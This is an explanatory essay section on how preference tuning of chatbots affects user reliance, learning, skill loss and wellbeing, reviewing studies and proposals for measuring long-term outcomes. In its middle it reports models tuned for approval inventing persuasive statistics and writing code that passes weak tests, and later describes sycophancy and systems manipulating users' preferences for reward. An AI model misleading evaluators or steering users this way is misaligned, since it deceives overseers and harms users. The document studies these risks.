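In a quiz about obscure capital cities, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI assistant's answers and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. When the assistant hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A chatbot that learns to drop its hedges therefore deprives users of a warning they would have acted on.

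Zhou and colleagues also had participants play 50 rounds with an assistant that was wrong half the time. After each round, participants learned whether they had been right to rely on it. The three groups had 25 people each:

- One assistant hedged only when it was wrong. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time.
- Another gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then used hedges correctly. Participants made the right decision 86% of the time in the later rounds.
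- The third hedged on five correct answers in the first 20 rounds and then used hedges correctly. Participants made the right decision 98% of the time in the later rounds.

A few confident mistakes made people worse at judging the assistant, even after its wording had become reliable. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants as likely spammers.

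The quiz doesn't show whether people check less as they get used to a chatbot. Participants learned of every mistake immediately, whereas someone who asks about a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong. Researchers could test for such a decline by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and counting how many the same users catch in the first week and the twelfth.

### Persuasive wrong answers

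Tuning might also teach a model to argue better for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long passages and defended its choices, and the other wrote programs. People judged whether the models' outputs were correct before and after tuning, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

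For the questions, the researchers used either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on people's judgements of this particular task. For the programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, as a substitute for human ratings.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
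| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After tuning, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often and accepted more of their mistakes. The question-answering model invented convincing statistics and quotations, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried but failed on harder cases.

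These results are not strong evidence that preference tuning causes overreliance, because the training was flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code. The reward models were not given the passages that the questions were about, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded convincing. The code also cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

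They then reran one of the three settings, the one that used questions and the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But unlike the original model, the newer one didn't gain reward while becoming less accurate. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the misleading behaviour. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

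People accepted more wrong answers from the tuned models, but the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary preference tuning. It is better evidence about tuning with a reward that is uncorrelated with accuracy. The covariance formula in the first section implies that such tuning leaves average accuracy unchanged, while features that make an answer sound right become more common. Commercial developers can come close to this situation when they ask raters to judge answers that the raters lack the time or knowledge to check.

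Chandna and colleagues accept that tuning for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in live products trained on user feedback, but they are less certain about models trained on paid raters' judgements.

### Fifteen minutes of help

People who use a chatbot regularly may also lose some of their ability to catch its mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what people can do alone after brief help from AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

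Some participants could use GPT-5 in a window beside the problems. It had been given the correct solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, they lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem. Each experiment lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

| Experiment | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
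|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a short test to select people before anyone received help, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

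A six-point drop after 15 minutes is still notable, but it may not be a loss of existing skill. The control group had just practised on similar problems, while many people in the AI group had only asked for answers. Some may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant, and their pay didn't depend on solving the problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who rarely work alone don't learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation, or whether the drop lasted beyond the session.

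In the second experiment, participants reported how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. This difference doesn't show that hints protect skill, because the people who asked for hints may already have been stronger. People in the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The assistant can't explain that gap if they didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. All groups had similar scores on the opening test, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed a difference in skill.

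There is a fairer way to estimate the effect on people who used the assistant. About 12% of the AI group said they hadn't used it. If its presence made no difference to them, the whole six-point gap comes from the other 88%:

$$\frac{0.77-0.71}{0.88}\approx 0.07$$

The estimated drop is therefore about seven points among people who used the assistant at all. It can't be divided reliably between those who wanted answers and those who wanted hints.

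### Developers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on a skill that programmers might need at work. This is a less artificial test than fractions, which adults can do with a calculator. The experiment gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

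Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than developers without it. The average developer with the assistant did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

This loss could lead to overreliance later. If a chatbot makes ten mistakes, a developer who catches seven leaves three in the program, while a less skilled developer who catches only four leaves six.

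The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster on average. Some spent several minutes writing a single question. But everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted developers by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
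|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people more than the approach. The table still gives reason to doubt a simple contrast between answers and hints. Like the four who delegated everything, the two highest scorers received finished code, but they then asked questions until they understood it.

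Four people moved from asking questions to handing over the work within a single session. Critics of chatbots worry about this kind of drift, but the second task may simply have been harder, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible.

### A chatbot and a tutor built on the same model

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned students to different kinds of help, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own approach. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 chatbot designed to give hints, or ordinary materials such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reports how the students did with this help and later without it, compared with those who had no chatbot.

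| Help during practice | Practice grades | Later grades without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Hint-giving tutor | +127% | no significant difference |

The researchers found that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and learned less. The tutor chatbot largely avoided this harm but didn't improve students' later grades. Students with either chatbot did better in practice than those without one, but no better afterwards, so practice grades would have been a poor guide to learning.

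The trial is the best evidence here that the style of help affects learning. But the researchers also gave the tutor correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, so its advantage may have come from that information rather than from giving hints instead of answers.

Full solutions can also teach people who study them, though they do little for people who only copy the final answer. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (2024), a study of 274 people, participants who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. This is evidence against the idea that complete answers are harmful in themselves.

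Microsoft's evidence review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) likewise warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm memory and critical thinking when students use them without guidance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an AI mentor that refused to supply answers and asked students to reflect on their strategies. Its researchers conclude that the value of AI in education may depend less on the model than on the teaching design around it.

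### Skill loss without preference tuning

If tools with no preference tuning also erode skill, the drop in these trials may come mainly from having help at all. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who regularly used AI to help find growths in the bowel. This kind of AI doesn't hold conversations and wasn't tuned to give replies that doctors would enjoy.

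The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

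This before-and-after comparison had no randomised group, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. But if AI was the cause, it weakened a skill the doctors already had, whereas the developers and many of the students had failed to learn something new. It also did so without any of the social or persuasive traits that preference tuning might encourage.

If tuning had a large influence on learning, differently tuned chatbots might produce noticeably different results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference between platforms or model versions. This is weak evidence against a large influence, because the leading chatbots may all have been tuned in similar ways. The same analysis found no significant difference by length of use, so it provides no clear evidence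 that effects on learning grow over time.

### Whether tuning favours finished answers

Preference tuning is responsible for skill loss only to the extent that it makes a chatbot give more finished answers, or fewer replies that make the user think, than it otherwise would. The size of that change matters. Suppose that students lose 17% of their exam grade if a chatbot always gives them finished answers and nothing if it always gives hints, and that the loss is proportional in between. A tuned chatbot that gives finished answers 95% of the time then costs them

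$$0.95\times 17\%\approx 16.2\%$$

If a chatbot without preference tuning would have given finished answers 80% of the time, their loss with it would have been 13.6%, and tuning would account for only about a sixth of the actual loss. If it would have given finished answers 50% of the time, tuning would account for almost half. These figures are invented, and the trials by Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Bastani and colleagues don't provide real ones because none of them compared chatbots with different preference tuning.

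The effect probably depends on the request. When someone types "answer?", almost any chatbot that follows instructions will give the answer, and tuning can hardly change a behaviour that a model already shows nearly every time (see the first section). Tuning can have a larger effect on vague requests such as "help me with this paragraph", where a rewrite and a set of questions are both reasonable replies.

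Researchers could test whether preference tuning favours a good hint or a full solution by having learners, teachers and reward models rate both as replies to the same request. None of the three trials did this, so the least supported step in any argument that uses them against preference tuning is the claim that raters' preferences lead models to give finished answers.

Other evidence is indirect and mixed. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant used it mainly to get answers, and 27% used it for hints or clarification. But they were paid a fixed fee to solve fraction problems and had little reason to learn. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, sent 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. Requests are also an unreliable guide to ratings, since someone who asks for an answer may still rate a good hint highly.

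Evidence from earlier sections is also mixed. Meta AI asked fewer follow-up questions after tuning on hearts, but simulated users in the therapy and advice experiments tended to approve of replies that asked them something. Anthropic's preference model, on average, neither favored nor penalized disempowering replies much. None of these results concerns homework or programming, where users may find a finished answer much more appealing.

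Bastani and colleagues' trial also suggests that developers can change a chatbot's style of help without retraining it. Both versions used GPT-4, and the researchers made one a tutor by giving it different instructions and extra material. If a company offers only the version without the tutoring setup, that decision may lead students to learn less, regardless of what raters preferred.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

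A defender of current chatbots can reply that people often want finished work. Someone who needs a letter to her landlord translated by noon hasn't asked to be taught the language. Shen and Tamkin cite trials in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more issues and programmers finish a task 55.5% faster. A chatbot that withheld answers to protect its users' skills would treat adults as pupils and take away much of this benefit.

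Some skills are also worth losing if the tool is nearly always available. Suppose that AI raises the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma by g points when they use it, and that they use it in a share a of examinations. If the six-point fall in unaided detection is real, doctors find as many adenomas overall as before when

$$a\,g=6(1-a)$$

If clinicians have AI in 90% of examinations, it needs to raise detection by only about 0.7 points to make up for the lost skill, compared with six points if they have it in half. The calculation leaves out the risk that the system fails everywhere at once, and a patient examined on a day without AI is still affected by the clinician's loss of skill.

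The reply is weaker when people need the skill to supervise the tool or to learn something else. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz and expect memory for syntax to matter less as AI coding tools spread. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to judge whether AI-written code is safe to use. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that children need to learn fractions before algebra, even though a calculator can handle fractions. This is a good reason to worry about children, but it applies less clearly to the adults in their experiments.

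A chatbot often can't tell whether a user needs to learn a skill or only needs the result. "Fix this paragraph" could come from a student preparing for an exam or from a plumber writing to a customer. The user may know the difference. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers in both groups said they had enjoyed the task, but those without AI reported learning more. A chatbot developer who asks users only whether they liked a session could therefore miss a loss that the same users would have reported if asked what they had learned.

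## Ways to bring later outcomes into training

Researchers have proposed several ways to make chatbot training reflect what happens to users later. A company could observe later outcomes, predict them from early signs, or write rules intended to improve them. Observation is slow and expensive, and predictions and rules can be wrong. Using a chatbot may also influence a person's later opinion of it.

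### Asking users again

The simplest approach is to ask for a second rating after the user has acted on a reply. Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed a browser extension that picks the moment automatically. A language model sorts each conversation into a topic, such as travel or homework. When the user later views an email on the same topic, the extension compares the email's words with the conversation's. If more than half of the distinct words across the two texts appear in both, the extension shows the user the old conversation and asks her to rate it again.

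This rule misses many real consequences. A booking confirmation with 100 distinct words can never match a conversation with 300, because the overlap can't exceed a third. The rule also misses many homework outcomes, because few students get an email when an essay turns out badly, and homework made up 69% of the captured conversations.

The second ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Users can discover that kind of mistake within two days, but dependence takes longer to detect.

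The statistical evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of pairs. Clarity ratings fell in all 29 cases where they changed, but the p-value was 0.068. A standard version of the test gives exactly that value when four people's ratings all change in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably tested one average per participant, and the clarity result may depend on four people.

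Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the second ratings. A company that did would have to allow for users who don't answer. If 20 of 100 users regret following some advice, and a quarter of them answer compared with half of the satisfied users, the company receives 5 unhappy ratings and 40 happy ones, and would estimate the regret rate at 11% instead of 20%. Asking can also change the users. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, which may be good for her but makes her ratings less typical.

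### How many people a later outcome takes

Effects that build up over many replies require a comparison between whole versions of a chatbot, as the first section explained. For a difference of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.68}{0.20^2}=392\quad\text{for } d=0.20$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 0.20 in social satisfaction between users of sycophantic and neutral chatbots. To detect a gap of 0.05, a company would need 6,272 people per group. If half the participants skip the final survey, the company has to recruit twice as many, and those who complete it may differ between the groups.

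A large company could easily run such a trial, but it would learn only which of two versions did better. A rater can compare two replies in minutes, and Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train their shopping assistant. To get 10,000 comparisons from trials with two groups of 392 people, a company would have to follow 7.84 million people for weeks and build thousands of versions of its chatbot. Even then, it wouldn't know which replies had caused the differences. Anderson and colleagues warn that when feedback on the real goal is this sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

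Like retention, later outcomes are therefore better suited to choosing between finished versions than to scoring replies. Measuring them needn't delay every release, because a company could leave a random group of users on the old version and compare their outcomes with those of updated users a month later. But the company would discover a harmful update only after most users had received it, and engineers wouldn't learn from the comparison alone how to build a better one.

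### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Economists who want to know how a school programme affects earnings at age 40 may use a surrogate, an early measure such as test scores that predicts the later outcome. A chatbot company could similarly look for signs in a conversation that predict how the user will be doing in a month.

Anderson and colleagues describe versions of this idea that require different amounts of resources. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. They give the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be harmless, but weeks of them can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation. Scoring replies on whether they help the user tolerate uncertainty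 would penalize this habit from the first reply, provided researchers had checked that the feature predicts later wellbeing.

A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Let Φ(s) be its prediction when the conversation has reached state s. The chatbot's reward for each turn then becomes

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose Φ is the predicted chance that a user will still be glad of her decision in a month. If a flattering reply lowers Φ from 0.60 to 0.50, the chatbot immediately loses 0.10 in reward. If a frank question instead raises Φ from 0.60 to 0.65, the chatbot gains 0.05. This helps with credit assignment because the chatbot gets a signal after each turn.

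Added up over a conversation of T turns, the extra terms cancel except for the last prediction and the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the developer sets the final prediction to zero and adds the real outcome once it is known, the only prediction left in the total reward is the first, which the chatbot can't influence. A poor predictor may slow learning but doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. If the developer skips the follow-up and treats the last prediction as the outcome, the chatbot can earn more through behaviour that makes the prediction too high. The method therefore reduces the number of real outcomes needed but still requires some.

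Anderson and colleagues' most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by preferring those that led to less regret. This avoids dividing credit between turns, but someone has to collect the outcomes.

Surrogates can also point in the wrong direction. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic chatbot but were less satisfied with their social lives over three weeks. Suppose that, in past data, each extra point of mood after a chat went with 0.1 points more social satisfaction later. If flattery raises mood by 2 points but also lowers social satisfaction by 0.4 points by making friends seem like hard work, the predicted and actual effects are

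$$\text{predicted: } 0.1\times 2=+0.2,\qquad \text{actual: } 0.2-0.4=-0.2$$

A company can find the missing 0.4 only by running trials long enough to measure both mood and satisfaction. It would have to repeat some of them after changing the training, because a chatbot tuned to raise the surrogate may do so in ways unrelated to the outcome. Chai found that conversation length was a poor guide even to retention, a commercial goal.

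### OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance

A developer can also write rules based on what it expects to be good for users and train the chatbot to follow them, without waiting for outcomes. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2025 the company made it more explicit that ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

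OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. When it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it is also supposed to avoid romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

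OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If it had 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The company then compared an updated GPT-5 with older models on conversations that suggested emotional reliance:

| How OpenAI judged the replies | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | about 80% fewer replies that broke the rules |
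| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% followed the rules, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

These are large improvements in how well the model follows OpenAI's rules. But the company used the same guidelines to train and evaluate the model, so a high score partly shows that the model learned those guidelines. It also chose difficult conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the 50% doesn't describe ordinary use. The clinicians' ratings are more independent. Across the three mental-health topics OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, people guessing at random would agree on about 50%.

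These figures come from model replies and transcripts, so they don't measure what happened to the users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* tests for emotional reliance by having a language model check replies for disallowed content. The Astra card reports better scores than GPT-5.6 Sol's on emotional reliance among under-18s, but that test also grades the model's behaviour. Anthropic's published figures on reliance, from the study by Sharma and colleagues, come from transcripts.

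OpenAI's published example illustrates the difficulty. A user says she would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks her, says it is there to add to what people give her, not to replace them, and asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. Clinicians may well prefer this to a reply that returns her affection. But the closing question also invites her to keep talking, and only a trial could show whether replies like this lead lonely people to see more of their friends over the next month.

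### A mode tuned for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want companies to keep their ordinary chatbots and offer a separate mode for people who seek help with their lives. Developers of such a mode would have to make three choices that current training makes by default:

- The horizon: current training rewards what the user likes at the end of a turn. The new mode would aim for later outcomes such as less regret or progress towards a goal.
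- The interests: advice about a quarrel also affects the other person, who never gets to rate it. Developers would limit harm to people outside the conversation.
- The role: a chatbot now mostly does as it is told. The user could instead choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her.

An assistant in coach mode would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. It would watch for patterns over time, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and might slow the conversation down or point out the pattern to them. The company would disclose what it optimised the mode for, later survey some users with standard questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and repeat its tests after each major update.

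The people with the most to gain from a coaching mode may be the least likely to switch it on, given how many chose the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Those who do switch it on may already be good at taking criticism, so comparing them with everyone else would make the mode look better than it is. A company could avoid this bias by giving the mode to a random half of the people who ask for it and making the others wait a month.

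The mode would also need intimate data, since a chatbot can't detect months of lost sleep without a record of what people told it. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from people who agree. Gebreegziabher and colleagues offer a practical example, an extension that keeps browsing history on the user's own computer and asks to share only the part between a conversation and a related email. Some participants still wanted to approve individual pages. Each of these restrictions protects users but also makes it harder to learn what happened to them.

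It is also unclear how much of this requires new training. Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions and interface changes will keep conflicting with a model tuned for approval. But the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial largely avoided harming learning with only instructions and extra material. Nobody has compared a wellbeing mode made with instructions to one made by training. It makes sense to try instructions first because they take less work than training, especially since the main obstacle, measuring later outcomes, is the same for both.

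### When use changes what a person wants

A later judgement is a good standard only if the chatbot hasn't distorted it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change the preferences people use to judge them. In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one at +100.

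If leaving him alone scores 0 and he rates each exposure as it happens, H exposures in a row earn a total of

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

A system that plans only one step ahead will leave Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead gets more reward by converting him. If Bob instead gives all his ratings at the end, he is already a believer by then and rates even the first exposure +100, so even a system that plans one step ahead gets more reward by converting him. Hindsight feedback can therefore reward manipulation more than immediate feedback does. It worked well for televisions because the purchase didn't change what the customer wanted.

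Training a system over a longer horizon doesn't reliably help either. The system can learn that clickbait loses the user's trust, but it also has more time to change the user and benefit from the change.

Developers could judge everything by what a user wanted at the start, but this can trap people in preferences they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences. Following people's original wishes can also lead them into lives they hate. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet, and a system serving that ambition keeps him writing long after he has come to dislike the life.

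Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence in some example or is too cautious to be very useful. Under one of the cautious objectives, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to no system. Bob's two versions disagree, so the system does nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each objective can fail but not that it would fail often with real chatbots.

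The growing preference for AI support in the OpenAI and MIT trial, for example, suggests that chatbots change preferences in practice. A user whose preference has shifted this way will probably rate a chatbot's constant availability more highly than before, whether she has discovered that AI support is useful or come to depend on it.

In their paper on human-AI relationships, Kirk and colleagues propose the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI system with people's goals while accounting for how they and the system influence each other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social cues to shape what people want or how they judge it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it earns short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms people's long-term wellbeing.

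Kirk and colleagues suggest understanding users' interests through three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. Developers could use these needs to find outcomes that depend less on users' opinions of the chatbot. A student's fondness for the chatbot won't by itself improve an essay she writes without help, and a phone log can show whether someone still calls her friends. But the needs can conflict. A chatbot that refuses to rewrite a student's paragraph may build her competence while overriding her choice, and Kirk and colleagues leave open how to weigh competence against autonomy.

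### Who decides what is good for the user

An adult who wants a rewritten paragraph or a flattering companion may object that her long-term good is none of the company's business. This objection is strong because people disagree about what wellbeing is, and a company would be applying its own answer to millions of them. Users would also find this influence hard to detect, because a friendly reply tuned to steer them towards the company's idea of a better life is less noticeable than a refusal.

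A company that tunes for approval or retention has also chosen an aim, usually without telling users what that aim does to them, so leaving the training as it is doesn't solve the problem. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask companies to disclose what each mode is for and to let users choose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, on the grounds that no default suits everyone. OpenAI could make frankness a default and keep a few fixed rules for serious harm.

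Letting people choose a mode works better when they know what they are choosing. They learn little from a label such as "coach", but from a trial result they would learn what happened to others who used the mode. Anderson and colleagues accept that labels and defaults would still steer people, and want auditors to examine these too.

People's choices also change over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Obeying the new request would defeat the purpose of her earlier instruction, but refusing would overrule an adult's decision about what she eats. As a compromise, Alice could decide in advance how hard the setting should be to undo, for example by making any change take effect the next day. She would still control the setting, but a momentary craving would not be enough to override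 it.

The user's later regret is an appealing standard because it reflects her values instead of the company's. But a chatbot can reduce regret by persuading people not to mind bad decisions, as well as by helping them make better ones. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well, so she eats badly and doesn't regret it. Regret is therefore more useful as a warning than as a training target. When many users regret following a chatbot's advice, the company has good reason to investigate, but low regret doesn't prove that the advice was good.

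A safer test would count a change as a benefit only if it meets a goal the user set at the start and she still endorses the change later. Where possible, the company would also check for the change using evidence other than her opinion. For example, a student might say in January that she wants to write essays without help by June. An unaided essay in June would show whether she can, and she could say whether she still thinks learning to do it was worth the effort. The test would protect her from a chatbot that talked her out of her goal, but it would give no credit to one that helped her realise in March that she would rather spend the time on chemistry.
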